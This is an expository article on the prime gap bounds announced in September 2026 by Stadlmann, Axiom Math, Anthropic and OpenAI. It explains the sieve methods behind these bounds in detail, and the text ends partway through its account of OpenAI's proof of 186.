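# The prime gap bounds AI companies announced after Stadlmann's record, September 2026

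## What was announced, and how a prime gap bound is proved

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, but close pairs such as 11 and 13, or 10,007 and 10,009, have been found as far out as anyone has looked. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Nobody has proved it, but number theorists have proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most some larger number, such as 246. This larger number is called a prime gap bound, and 246 remained the smallest proved bound from 2014 until the end of August 2026.

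The bound then fell several times within four days. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, lowered it to 240. Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, followed with 212 in a draft by Charton, Hong and colleagues (2026), *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a proof of 186, *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes* (2026), and credited it to its model GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced 188, according to Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who set GPT-6 Astra to work on the problem. Su gave that figure in an interview with the journalist Han Yangmei (韩, 2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186*).

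| Bound | Made public | Announced by | Credit for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 31 August 2026 | Julia Stadlmann | Stadlmann |
| 212 | 3 September 2026 | Axiom Math | nine named authors, with the company's AI system |
| 188 | 3 September 2026, on Su's account | Anthropic | an AI model |
| 186 | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |

Axiom announced its bound on the morning of 3 September, a few hours before OpenAI, according to *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), which names AxiomProver as the system behind the bound of 212. The companies' documents are consistent with this. Axiom's draft is dated 3 September. OpenAI's paper is dated 30 August, but the company announced the result in a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its new model, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates that launch to 3 September.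 Both bounds were public by 20:52 UTC, early afternoon in California, when the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) posted about them.

Anthropic's place in the order is harder to determine. Su told Han that 188 came out straight after 212, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic's 186 came between them. Other people who followed the day online thought Anthropic came after OpenAI. theHigherGeometer, writing that afternoon, had heard of a third company but could not work out which one. This fits a late or quiet announcement better than one made before OpenAI's, but it is weak evidence.

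### What H_1 ≤ 186 means

The gap between the nth prime, p_n, and the next prime is p_{n+1} − p_n. H_1 is the smallest gap that occurs infinitely often, which the papers write as the lim inf of p_{n+1} − p_n. The twin prime conjecture is that H_1 = 2. The results in the table are upper bounds on H_1.

H_1 ≤ 186 means that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most 186 apart. Other gaps can be arbitrarily long, and the average gap near a large number x is about log x (the natural logarithm), which is 230 near 10^100 and 2,303 near 10^1000. Pairs at most 186 apart therefore become more exceptional as the numbers grow.

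The theorem also leaves open which gap occurs infinitely often. Apart from the gap between 2 and 3, all gaps between consecutive primes are even, which leaves 93 candidates from 2 to 186. At least one of them occurs infinitely often. Most mathematicians expect that all 93 do, but the proof does not rule out that only 186 does. It also does not show where such gaps occur, since its estimates hold only for "sufficiently large" x. Listing millions of twin primes by computer does not help, because the difficulty is showing that the list never ends.

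Until 2013, nobody had proved even that H_1 was finite. Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım came close in a 2009 paper, which proved that some gaps are arbitrarily small relative to the average gap. Yitang Zhang then proved in 2013 that H_1 ≤ 70,000,000. Polymath8a, an open online collaboration of mathematicians, tightened his argument and lowered the bound to 4,680. James Maynard redesigned the sieve and reached 600 with much simpler ingredients. Terence Tao, working independently, very nearly did the same at about the same time. In 2014 a second round of the collaboration, Polymath8b, developed Maynard's method further and reached 246. Stadlmann points out that all these proofs from Zhang's onwards use the method of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım. The proofs of 240, 212 and 186 use it too.

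### Admissible tuples

The method starts with a pattern of k whole numbers h_1, …, h_k and adds the same number n to each. The goal is to prove that at least two of n + h_1, …, n + h_k are prime for infinitely many n. The distance between those two primes is not chosen in advance.

Divisibility prevents some patterns from giving primes repeatedly. For the pattern {0, 2, 4}, the numbers n, n + 2 and n + 4 always leave three different remainders on division by 3, so one of them is a multiple of 3, and all three are prime only in the case 3, 5, 7. The members of {0, 2, 6} leave only the remainders 0 and 2 on division by 3, so n can be chosen so that none of n, n + 2 and n + 6 is a multiple of 3. Prime triples of this shape are easy to find, such as (5, 7, 11), (11, 13, 17) and (17, 19, 23).

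An admissible k-tuple is a set of k distinct whole numbers that, for every prime p, misses at least one remainder on division by p. Only the primes up to k need checking, because k numbers can leave at most k different remainders. The 40 numbers used for OpenAI's bound run from 0 to 186. They are all even, and none leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, remainder 4 on division by 5, or remainder 3 on division by 7. They also miss at least one remainder for each of the other eight primes below 40, from 11 to 37.

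Number theorists believe that every admissible k-tuple has infinitely many shifts in which all k numbers are prime. They can prove only a much weaker statement, DHL[k,2], named after Dickson, Hardy and Littlewood: every admissible k-tuple has infinitely many shifts containing at least two primes. If H(k) is the difference between the largest and smallest members of the narrowest admissible k-tuple, then two primes in a shift of that tuple are at most H(k) apart, so DHL[k,2] implies H_1 ≤ H(k). The number theory is needed only to prove DHL[k,2] for as small a k as possible.

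### Two primes from an average above one

Let N(n) be the number of primes among n + h_1, …, n + h_k. If the average of N(n) over all n between x and 2x were above 1, some n in that range would have N(n) at least 2, because N(n) is a whole number. But the plain average is far below 1 for large x. Numbers near x are prime with frequency about 1/log x, so 50 shifts give an average of about 50/log x, which is 0.22 near 10^100 and tends to zero as x grows.

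The remedy is a weighted average. Each n gets a sieve weight ν(n), a non-negative number that is large when the shifted numbers look likely to be prime and small otherwise. Suppose each of the 50 shifted numbers is prime with a weighted frequency of 2.002%. The weighted average of N(n) is then 50 × 0.02002 = 1.001. If every n had at most one prime among its shifted numbers, this average could not exceed 1, so at least one n between x and 2x has at least two. Repeating the argument for larger and larger x shows that there are infinitely many such n.

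The excess over 1 is tiny in practice, but it only has to be positive for all large x. *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes* compares two sums over n between x and 2x. S_1 is the total of the weights, and S_2 counts each weight once for every prime among the shifted numbers. The goal is to prove that S_2 > S_1. The argument does not show which two of the 50 shifted numbers are prime, so the resulting theorem cannot give a specific difference.

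What weight does the job? The ideal one would be 1 when all the shifted numbers are prime and 0 otherwise, but nobody can evaluate sums over it, since that would already require knowing how often the event happens. The weight has to favour primes and still be simple enough to add up. Atle Selberg's solution from the 1940s was to build it out of divisors. For a whole number m, form the sum

λ_F(m) = Σ μ(d) F(log d / log x), taken over the divisors d of m.

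Here μ is the Möbius function, so μ(d) is 0 if the square of a prime divides d, and otherwise +1 or −1 according to whether d has an even or an odd number of prime factors. F is a smooth function that vanishes once d passes some cutoff. If m is a prime above the cutoff, the only divisor that counts is d = 1, and the sum is F(0). If m is twice a large prime, the divisors 1 and 2 both count, with opposite signs, and their terms nearly cancel because log 2 is negligible beside log x. Numbers with small prime factors thus get a sum near zero. For a k-tuple, the proof multiplies k such sums, one for each n + h_i, adds several of these products with suitable coefficients, and squares the total so that the weight is never negative.

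Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım let the coefficients depend only on the product of the k divisors d_1, …, d_k, while Maynard and Tao let them depend on each divisor separately. Choosing a weight then amounts to choosing a function of k variables t_1, …, t_k, where t_i = log d_i / log x is the size of the ith divisor on a logarithmic scale. The function's support is the region of k-dimensional space where it may be non-zero.

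Before any of this, the proofs use the "W-trick" to handle the biases that small prime factors cause (Gong 2026, a student paper that sets out the method). They restrict n to a single remainder b on division by W, the product of all primes up to log log log x, choosing b so that no n + h_i shares a prime factor with W. Admissibility guarantees that such a b exists: for each small prime p, n has a possible remainder that leaves no n + h_i divisible by p, and the Chinese remainder theorem combines these remainders into one.

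### Squares make moduli

The next step is to evaluate the two sums. Expanding the square in the weight produces many terms, each pairing one list of divisors d_1, …, d_k with another list e_1, …, e_k. A pair contributes for those n where d_i and e_i both divide n + h_i for every i. By the Chinese remainder theorem, these n form one arithmetic progression, that is, the numbers a, a + q, a + 2q and so on. Apart from the small factor W, the modulus q is the least common multiple of the two divisor products. If the divisor products run up to x^0.25, the moduli run up to x^0.5, because squaring the weight doubles the exponent.

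This causes no trouble for S_1, which requires counting all whole numbers between x and 2x in a progression with modulus q. There are x/q of them, give or take one, and the errors stay too small to matter for moduli well beyond the square root of x.

S_2 requires a count of primes in the same progression, which is much harder. Primes should be spread evenly among the progressions that can contain them. Of the 1,229 primes below 10,000, leaving out 2, 609 have remainder 1 when divided by 4 and 619 have remainder 3. For a modulus q, φ(q) of the q possible remainders share no factor with q, and each of those progressions should contain about π(x)/φ(q) of the π(x) primes up to x. This was proved for fixed q in the nineteenth century, but the sieve uses moduli that grow with x, and nobody can guarantee an even split for each of those moduli individually.

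It is enough to bound the error on average over many moduli. Charton and colleagues define the primes to have level of distribution θ if, for every A, the sum of the worst errors for each modulus q ≤ x^θ is less than x/(log x)^A once x is large enough. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, from 1965, establishes this for every θ below 1/2. It is an equidistribution estimate, meaning a bound on how unevenly the primes are distributed, on average over a family of moduli. Here the family includes all moduli up to almost √x, with no condition on how they factor.

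The range stops at √x because the standard proof depends on an inequality called the large sieve, which bounds the total error for moduli up to Q by roughly Q√x. There are only about x/log x primes to distribute, so once Q passes √x, the bound is larger than the number of primes and gives no information. There is no sign that the primes themselves are distributed differently beyond that point. If their counts fluctuated like random ones, the total error would stay small for moduli almost up to x, and the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture is that it does. The limit comes from the proof technique, and proofs of bounded gaps have had to work within it or find a way around it.

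This limits the weight the sieve can use. Moduli must stay below x^(1/2), so the divisor products must stay below x^(1/4), which means the weight's support must lie in the region t_1 + … + t_k < 1/4. In 2013 Zhang got past this limit by proving a new estimate for moduli slightly larger than x^(1/2), but only for smooth moduli, which have only small prime factors.

### From sums to integrals

With the errors under control, only the main terms of S_1 and S_2 are left, and they turn out to be proportional to two integrals. Let F now stand for the function of k variables obtained by differentiating the function in the weight once in each variable. Then

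I(F) = ∫ F(t_1, …, t_k)² dt_1 … dt_k,

J(F) = ∫ ( ∫ F(t_1, …, t_k) dt_k )² dt_1 … dt_{k−1},

and S_1 corresponds to I(F) while S_2 corresponds to kJ(F), one copy of J for each shift. The inner integral in J has a simple origin. When n + h_k is prime, its only divisor within the cutoff is 1, so t_k = 0, and the value of a function at 0 is, up to sign, the integral of its derivative.

The proof reduces to finding an F on the permitted support that satisfies the variational inequality, kJ(F)/I(F) > 1. Most authors stretch the support by a factor of four, to the region t_1 + … + t_k ≤ 1. Because J has one more integration than I, this makes the ratio four times as large, so it must exceed 4 instead of 1.

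A little calculation shows how hard the target is to hit. The simplest F is constant on the stretched region. For it the ratio equals 2k/(k + 1), which never reaches 2, no matter how many shifts one allows. The functions of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım depend only on the sum s = t_1 + … + t_k, and powers (1 − s)^l are the natural ones to try. They give

2k(2l + 1) / ((l + 1)(k + 2l + 1)).

With k = 1,000 and l = 15 this is 3.76, and with k = 1,000,000 and l = 500 it is 3.99. It approaches 4 as k and l grow but never reaches it, because (2l + 1)/(l + 1) is always below 2 and k/(k + 2l + 1) is always below 1. So the original method narrowly failed to prove bounded gaps. The target is 2/θ, and a level of distribution of 0.5001 would have brought it under 4. This is why Charton and colleagues can state that any θ above 1/2 would have made H_1 finite by the old method, and why Zhang's slight extension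 beyond √x had such a large effect once he had adapted the sieve to it.

Maynard and Tao removed the difficulty by letting F depend on the variables separately. The largest possible ratio then grows without limit, roughly like log k, so it passes 4 when k is large enough. The proof needs only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem as input. Maynard showed that k = 105 is enough, and H(105) = 600.

After that, the task is partly computational. If F is a combination of symmetric polynomials with unknown coefficients, both integrals become quadratic expressions in the coefficients, and the best ratio is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix problem that a computer can solve. The arithmetic has to be exact, or come with rigorous error bounds, because the margins are small. Axiom's final ratio, for instance, is 4.00438 against a target of 4. Divided by four, that is a weighted average of 1.0011 primes per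 shifted 45-tuple.

### How Polymath8b reached 50

Polymath8b proved that on the standard support the ratio can never exceed k log k/(k − 1). At k = 50 this is 3.992, below the required 4, so no polynomial of any degree could have made the method work for 50-tuples. The smallest k the collaboration reached on that support was 54, which gives a bound of 270. To go lower it needed a larger support, which the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem seemed to rule out.

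The solution starts from the fact that enlarging the support makes only S_2 harder to estimate. S_1 involves only counts of whole numbers, which are easy to estimate for moduli well past √x. S_2 does not have to be computed exactly, because proving S_2 > S_1 requires only a lower bound for it.

So let A be the divisor sum whose square is the weight, with divisor products now running up to x^0.26 instead of x^0.25. Squaring it makes moduli up to x^0.52, which is out of range for primes. Fix one shift i and look at those n for which n + h_i is prime. Let B be the part of A that uses only divisor products up to x^0.24. *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes*, which keeps this step, writes it as an identity:

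A² = 2AB − B² + (A − B)².

The last term is a square, so it is never negative, and dropping it cannot increase S_2. This leaves 2AB − B². The product AB has moduli up to x^(0.26 + 0.24) = x^0.50, and B² has moduli up to x^0.48. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers both if all the cutoffs are slightly lower than stated.

F may now be nonzero on the larger region t_1 + … + t_k ≤ 1 + ε, while the outer integral in J runs only over points whose remaining k − 1 coordinates add up to at most 1 − ε. This restriction reduces J, but for k = 50 the larger region for F compensates just enough. Using polynomials of degree up to 27 and ε = 1/25, Polymath8b found a ratio slightly above 4, which proves DHL[50,2] and therefore H_1 ≤ 246.

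The proof of 246 does not use Zhang's discovery. Estimates of his type reach larger moduli, which allows a larger support, but they apply only to moduli that factor suitably, which shrinks the support again. According to Stadlmann, this trade-off gives a net gain in the Polymath approach for clusters of three or more primes, but not for pairs. Charton and colleagues consider it the structural reason 246 stood for so long. The proofs of 240, 212 and 186 all keep the enlargement obtained by discarding a square, and add parts to the support where the moduli exceed √x but still factor well enough for estimates of Zhang's type.

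### Why the bounds fall in steps

Since k is a whole number, a better sieve lowers the bound only when it is good enough to remove an entire shift from the tuple. The bound then drops to the next value of H(k). These values have no simple formula, but Thomas Engelsma's exhaustive computer searches settled them for every k up to 342, so no narrower tuples remain to be found in that range. Stadlmann therefore calls 240 the smallest possible improvement on 246, and she offered it as a proof of concept for a method that she expected to go further. *Bounded Gaps Between Primes: An Upper Bound of 236* (Song and Yue, 2026), a preprint that a cryptography archive received on 4 September, gives the next value below hers.

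| k | H(k) | Bound of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 246 | Polymath8b |
| 49 | 240 | Stadlmann |
| 48 | 236 | Song and Yue |
| 45 | 212 | Axiom Math |
| 41 | 188 | Anthropic |
| 40 | 186 | OpenAI |
| 39 | 182 | later work |

The bound falls unevenly as the tuple gets shorter. Shortening the tuple from 48 shifts to 45 lowers the bound by 24, but going from 41 to 40 lowers it by only 2. The lengths missing from the table give bounds of 226, 216, 210, 200 and 196, so this method cannot produce a best bound of, for example, 220. The size of a drop also doesn't show how much work it took. Su told Han that the last step, from 188 to 186, was the most laborious part of OpenAI's result. Tuple length is a fairer measure of progress. Compared with Polymath8b's tuple of 50 shifts, Stadlmann's has one fewer, Axiom's has five fewer, and OpenAI's has ten fewer.

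### Where the method ends

The strongest conjectured equidistribution estimates would reduce k to 3. Under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, θ can be as close to 1 as one likes, and the target ratio drops from 4 to 2. Maynard showed that five shifts then suffice, which gives a bound of H(5) = 12. A generalised form of the conjecture makes the same assumption about a wider class of sequences, built by multiplying together numbers from two ranges. Polymath8b used it to reach k = 3. The narrowest admissible triples are {0, 2, 6} and {0, 4, 6}, so the bound is 6.

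The method cannot go further, even with better estimates, because of the parity obstacle, which Selberg identified. A sieve relies on counts in arithmetic progressions, and these counts do not show whether a number has an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose we delete every n for which n and n + 2 both have an even number of prime factors or both have an odd number. About half of all n should remain, and as far as anyone can tell they are spread over arithmetic progressions as evenly as before. A proof of the twin prime conjecture that used only those counts would therefore work equally well on the remaining n. But no twin primes remain, because n and n + 2 each have one prime factor when both are prime, so no proof of that kind can exist.

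Among n, n + 2 and n + 6, at least two must have the same parity in their number of prime factors, so no deletion can rule out all the pairs at once. But we can rule out the close pairs by keeping only those n for which n + 2 differs in parity from both n and n + 6. Then only n and n + 6, at distance 6, can both be prime. Polymath8b turned this idea into an argument that 6 is the best bound that sieve methods alone can give.

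In principle, the bound can be lowered from 186 to as little as 6, depending on how far equidistribution estimates can go past √x and how much of the support they can cover. Su told Han that he expected others to lower 186 soon, but thought a single-digit bound without unproved assumptions would require an essential improvement to the sieve itself. He described getting from 6 to 2 as a structural difficulty that finer numerical optimisation will not remove.

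## Stadlmann's proof of 240

Stadlmann reached 240 by finding a way to use estimates of Zhang's type in the sieve, which the proof of 246 does not do. She works at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, according to Kowal (2026), in *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni*. She had already used such estimates on a related problem, which asks how closely m + 1 primes can cluster infinitely often. Polymath8b's bound for that problem grows like e^(3.822m). Roger Baker and Alastair Irving lowered the constant to 3.815 in 2017, and Stadlmann lowered it to 3.8075 in 2025. For pairs of primes, where m = 1, the losses from using these estimates had outweighed the gains.

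### The cost of smooth moduli

Suppose an estimate covers moduli up to x^0.504 whose prime factors are all below x^0.03. The simplest way to produce only such moduli is to keep every coordinate t_i below 0.03. This works because a divisor d_i below x^0.03 cannot have a prime factor above x^0.03. The sum of the coordinates can then be as large as 0.252 instead of 0.25, but the function F must be zero wherever any coordinate exceeds 0.03.

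This loss reduces J, the integral that measures S_2. Its inner integral runs over one coordinate, which can now go only up to 0.03 instead of up to the total minus the other coordinates. With 50 shifts, this cut removes too much. It removes less for clusters of three or more primes, because they need tuples of many thousands of shifts, and the coordinates are then mostly far smaller.

### A support in two parts

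Stadlmann's idea is to keep everything that the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem already allows, and to restrict only what she adds. Her support is the union of two regions. The Bombieri–Vinogradov region, S_BV, contains the points with

t_1 + … + t_k ≤ 1/4.

The outer region, S_Z, contains the points with

1/4 ≤ t_1 + … + t_k ≤ 1/4 + ω,

provided that the coordinates larger than a threshold δ add up to at most b_m, where m is the number of such coordinates. Here ω is a few thousandths, so S_Z is a thin layer on the outside of S_BV.

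Suppose δ is 0.028 and b_1 and b_2 are both 0.15. A point with one coordinate of 0.2 and a total of 0.24 is in the support, because S_BV puts no condition on single coordinates. If the total rises to 0.252, the point is no longer in the support. A different point with a total of 0.252 is in the support if its only coordinates above 0.028 are 0.08 and 0.05.

Squaring the sieve weight pairs each point of the support with every other point, and each pair gives moduli. If both points lie in S_BV, the moduli are at most √x, and the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers them once the cutoffs are lowered slightly. If at least one point lies in S_Z, the moduli can exceed √x, and the proof needs an estimate of Zhang's type.

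The cap on large coordinates makes this possible. If a point of S_Z has total 0.252 and its large coordinates add up to at most 0.15, its other coordinates add up to at least 0.102. Each of these other coordinates represents a divisor below x^δ, so the divisor's prime factors are also below x^δ. The product of these divisors is a smooth number of size at least x^0.102 that divides the modulus whatever the other point contributes.

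### Why a smooth factor is enough

Estimates of Zhang's type need moduli that split into divisors of prescribed sizes. Charton and colleagues compare the smooth factor, the product of a modulus's small primes, to small change, because multiplying by these primes can enlarge a divisor that is too small. Suppose a modulus of size x^0.504 has two large prime factors, x^0.15 and x^0.12, and otherwise only primes below x^0.028. The estimate needs a divisor between x^0.37 and x^0.40, but the product of the two large primes is only x^0.27. Multiplying by the small primes one at a time raises the exponent by less than 0.028 each time, and the required range is 0.03 wide, so one of the resulting divisors must fall within it.

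A modulus that is the product of two primes near x^0.25 has no such divisor and no small prime factors to choose from. The caps exclude moduli like this from the range above √x.

But they do not make the moduli smooth. A point of S_BV may have a single coordinate of 0.25, and the corresponding divisor may be prime. Pairing this point with one from S_Z then gives a modulus above √x with a prime factor as large as x^(1/4). Polymath8a relaxed smoothness to dense divisibility, which requires divisors close to every prescribed size, but even that can fail here. Suppose the modulus is the product of a prime near x^0.25, a prime near x^0.15 and a smooth factor of size x^0.103. It has no divisor between x^0.103 and x^0.15, but it has one between x^0.42 and x^0.45, since the two large primes multiply to about x^0.40 and small primes from the smooth factor can supply the rest.

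Stadlmann could not apply the published estimates directly because her moduli do not meet their hypotheses. She went back to the proofs to find out which divisors they actually use.

### The relaxed estimates

The proofs begin by rewriting the indicator function of the primes, which is 1 at primes and 0 elsewhere, as a combination of simpler sequences. Each counts the ways to write n as a product of factors of given sizes, for example one near x^0.42 and one near x^0.58. To show that such a sequence is evenly spread over progressions, the proofs split the modulus q by taking a divisor r slightly smaller than one of the factors of n. They then reduce the problem to bounding exponential sums, which are sums of complex numbers of absolute value 1 that should largely cancel.

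Stadlmann noticed that nine pages of Polymath8a's argument use dense divisibility only to obtain this one divisor r, so she assumed only that r exists. At a later stage, two of the published proofs, one by Polymath8a and one by Baker and Irving, use a bound for the exponential sums that requires another divisor of a convenient size. She replaced that bound in both proofs with a simpler one, also from Polymath8a's paper, which may give a weaker result but requires less of the modulus.

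She relaxed the conditions of five estimates in all. With the parameters she chose for 240, they divide the work as follows.

| Source of the estimate | Sequences it covers | Divisors that q must have |
|---|---|---|
| Polymath8a | two factors, the smaller above x^0.454 | r, just below the smaller factor |
| Polymath8a | two factors, the smaller from x^0.423 to x^0.454 | r, and a divisor of q/r |
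| Stadlmann's 2025 paper | two factors, the smaller from x^0.40 to x^0.423 | r, a divisor of q/r, and a divisor of r |
| Baker and Irving | two factors, one of which takes all whole-number values in a range around x^0.38 or higher | r, or nothing if that range lies above about x^0.506 |
| Polymath8a | products including three factors that each take all whole-number values in a range | one divisor between about x^0.34 and x^0.38 |

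The estimate from her 2025 paper has the strictest conditions, but nothing else covers the sequences whose smaller factor is between x^0.40 and x^0.423. It also limits how large the moduli can be. If the largest modulus is x^(2A), one of its conditions becomes 3A + δ < 0.7875 for her choice of the other parameters. Raising A allows larger moduli but requires a smaller δ, so more coordinates count as large and fall under the cap. As δ shrinks to zero, the moduli can approach x^0.525. This matches the level of 1/2 + 1/40 that *Visiting early at prime times* (2024) credits to her earlier work on smooth moduli.

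Stadlmann did not reproduce the original proofs, which fill more than 50 pages. She lists the changes page by page and advises reading them beside the originals. This is reasonable for small amendments, but nobody can check the most technical part of the proof from her paper alone. Charton and colleagues later restated the five estimates and wrote up proofs of them.

### Harman's sieve and the minorant

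With more ambitious parameters, some of the simpler sequences fall outside the range of every estimate in the table. Glyn Harman's sieve avoids this problem by not using the exact indicator of the primes. Baker and Irving first used it to study bounded gaps, and Stadlmann built it into her general theorem.

The sieve needs only a lower bound for S_2, so the indicator of the primes can be replaced by a minorant, a function that never exceeds it but is easier to estimate in progressions. Stadlmann's minorant is 1 at primes, 0 at most other numbers, and negative at certain products of five primes. These products come from the parts of the decomposition that nobody can estimate, and subtracting them from the indicator removes those parts from the calculation. The result is still a minorant because the indicator is 0 at a product of five primes.

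The replacement has two drawbacks. First, the minorant's total is smaller than the number of primes by a proportion c_1, so S_2 shrinks by the same proportion. This loss is only eight parts in a million for the minorant of Baker and Irving described in *Visiting early at prime times*.

The other cost comes from Polymath8b's enlargement of the support. That step discards a square multiplied by the indicator of the primes, which is safe because the product is never negative. If a minorant takes the indicator's place, the product can be negative, and discarding it could make S_2 look larger than it is. Stadlmann shows that her minorant never falls below −24, because its two subtracted sums count any number at most 4 and 20 times. She then allows for the worst case with a third integral K, which measures F² on the part of the support where the discarded square matters. The condition to prove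 becomes

k[(1 − c_1)J − c_2K] / I > 1,

with c_2 = 24.

Stadlmann's published method includes Harman's sieve, but the sieve contributes nothing to her bound of 240, and the proof avoids both losses. Let x^ξ be the smallest factor that the two-factor estimates can handle. Each of the five primes in the subtracted products must exceed x^(1 − 2ξ). Stadlmann's parameters give ξ = 0.4, so each prime would have to exceed x^0.2, and a number near x cannot have five such prime factors. With no products to subtract, the minorant is the indicator function of the primes, c_1 and c_2 are both zero, and the condition is again kJ/I > 1.

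### The support she used for 240

Stadlmann simplified the support as well. Her general theorem allows any number of layers, each with its own caps, and the union of S_BV and S_Z is the case of two. For 240 she used one layer:

- the coordinates add up to less than 0.2605
- the threshold δ is 0.028
- the coordinates above δ add up to at most 0.15 if there are one or two of them, and at most 0.17 if there are three or more

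The caps now apply to all points, even those whose total is below 1/4. No single coordinate can exceed 0.15, so the moduli never have a prime factor near x^(1/4). They can still have one near x^0.15, which is far too large for a smooth modulus. The largest moduli are of size x^0.506.

On the same scale, Polymath8b let the coordinates add up to 0.26, only slightly less than the new limit of 0.2605. The cutoff in the outer integral of J changes more, rising from 0.24 to 0.2455, so the proof discards less of S_2. In return, the support of F excludes points with too much weight in large coordinates. Most coordinates are below the threshold of 0.028, since 49 coordinates with a total below 0.2605 average less than 0.0054.

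With these numbers, one can check by hand that the moduli have the necessary divisors. The large factors of a modulus come from two points of the support, so they add up to at most 0.17 + 0.17 = 0.34 on the logarithmic scale. In four of the five estimates, one of the required divisors has room for at least 0.38, so all the large factors can go into it, and the small primes fill the remaining space.

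The estimate from the 2025 paper is tighter, with room for 0.32 in one space and 0.07 in another. If either point has at most two large coordinates, the large factors add up to at most 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.32 and fit in the bigger space. If both points have three or more, the smallest large coordinate of one of them is above 0.028, and it is below 0.057 because at least three such coordinates add up to at most 0.17. That coordinate fits in the smaller space, which leaves at most 0.312 for the bigger one.

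Charton and colleagues note a flaw in the printed version of this last condition. For moduli just below √x, it sets a negative limit on the size of one of the groups of factors, so even an empty group would exceed it. They avoid the problem by treating those moduli separately, and the flaw does not change the bound.

### Integrating in 49 variables

Stadlmann still had to find a function F on this support with kJ/I > 1 for k = 49. Like Maynard and Polymath8b, she used symmetric polynomials and solved an eigenvalue problem. Each matrix entry is an integral over a region in 49 dimensions, and she needed its exact value.

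Such integrals have a simple formula on the region t_1 + … + t_k ≤ 1, but the caps give her region a more complicated shape. Standard software was no help, because Mathematica could take ten minutes or more to integrate a polynomial in only 10 variables, and the time seemed to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

She first sorts the points by how many of their coordinates exceed δ. At most six can, since seven coordinates above 0.028 would add up to more than 0.17. The polynomials are symmetric, so it does not matter which coordinates are large. Each case combines two kinds of building block, one with every coordinate below δ and one with every coordinate above it.

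For a given polynomial, the integral over a building block is itself a polynomial in δ, with coefficients that change only when 1/δ passes a whole number. In two variables, for example, the region where both coordinates are at most δ and their sum is at most 1 has area δ² when δ is below 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1, a corner of the square lies beyond the line t_1 + t_2 = 1, so the area is 2δ − δ² − 1/2. A computer can store the coefficients of these polynomials instead of integrating.

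Stadlmann found a recursion that gives the coefficients for k variables from those for k − 1. To limit the number of different polynomials, she replaced powers such as (1 − t_1 − … − t_k)^b with an additional integral instead of expanding them. She then combined the building blocks by multiplying their lists of coefficients by matrices. The whole calculation consists of recursions and matrix multiplications.

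A computer can find the eigenvector using ordinary approximate arithmetic. Stadlmann rounded it to rational numbers and computed the ratio for the rounded vector exactly. If this ratio exceeds 1, the inequality holds, however inaccurate the approximation.

Many of the matrices are very large, and computing all the entries could take days even after Stadlmann had put much effort into speeding up the code. The code also used a lot of memory, because she had designed it for speed. Time and memory therefore limited the degree of the polynomials. Polymath8b had gone up to degree 27. Stadlmann's introduction gives her own limit as 21, but a later section gives it as 19. Degree 21 provides 846 functions and degree 27 provides 2,526, counted the way Charton and colleagues count their own basis, so degree 27 would have meant about nine times as many matrix entries.

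The paper also gives readers the least material for checking this step. It states that a suitable vector exists but prints neither the vector nor the ratio. Stadlmann said she would upload the code after adding comments. As of 7 September, the MathWorld entry *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* (Weisstein, 2026) listed no check of her proof by a proof assistant.

### Room left in the method

Stadlmann wrote that she stopped at a proof of concept "due to limited resources and limited time". She had developed the general theorems to prove better bounds. theHigherGeometer, who described her work as free of AI, thought the improvement was small because the real novelty was the technique.

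The degree of her polynomials supports her view that the method could go further. Every function available at degree 21 is also available at degree 27, so the larger basis could raise the best ratio and cannot lower it. She reduced the tuple from 50 shifts to 49 with about a third as many functions as Polymath8b needed for 50. This does not show how many more shifts a larger computation would have removed, since the gain from each extra degree could be small.

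Stadlmann's choice of support left more room for improvement. She used one layer, although her theorem allows several, and chose caps that were easy to verify by hand. Her paper describes how a computer could search for nearly optimal caps, at least when only a few coordinates are large, but she did not need such a search to prove 240. Axiom Math's later proof also used polynomials of degree 21 but needed only 45 shifts, so much of the room for improvement was in the choice of parameters.

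## OpenAI's proof of 186

OpenAI's proof establishes DHL[40,2], using nine fewer shifts than Stadlmann needed. Like hers, it covers the moduli above √x with estimates of Zhang's type. The proofs differ mainly in how they ensure that these moduli have the divisors the estimates require. Stadlmann weakened the hypotheses of published estimates until her moduli satisfied them. OpenAI's paper, *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes*, keeps a standard hypothesis, dense divisibility, and works out more precisely which combinations of divisors satisfy it.

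The bound of 186 comes from applying DHL[40,2] to a 40-tuple that begins 0, 2, 6, 12, 20 and ends 176, 180, 182, 186. The full tuple is formed from the 41 primes from 11 to 197 by removing 19, 29, 73, 107 and 139, adding the composite numbers 121, 143, 169 and 187, and subtracting 11 from every number. Shifting the tuple by 11 therefore gives 36 primes. DHL[40,2] guarantees only that infinitely many shifts contain at least two primes.

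### The sums A and B

The sieve weight is A(n)², where A(n) is a sum over lists of 40 divisors, one divisor of each n + h_i. The product of the 40 divisors can be as large as x^0.2742997, so squaring A gives moduli up to x^0.5485994. The proof can still evaluate S_1, but it cannot evaluate S_2 directly because no known estimate for the number of primes is accurate enough for moduli of that size.

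Instead, it compares A with a shorter sum B, defined separately for each shift h_i. When n + h_i is prime, its only divisor that can appear in A is 1, because no divisor in A has a prime factor above x^0.19037. A(n) then depends only on the divisors of the other 39 numbers. B(n) approximates this 39-divisor sum, using only lists of divisors whose product is at most x^0.2499106033.

For any A and B,

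A² = 2AB − B² + (A − B)².

As in the proof of 246, discarding the last square is safe because it is never negative and the proof needs only a lower bound for S_2. The loss is small if B is close to A. For example, if B is 80% of A, the remaining terms 2AB − B² equal 96% of A², since 2 × 0.8 − 0.8² = 0.96.

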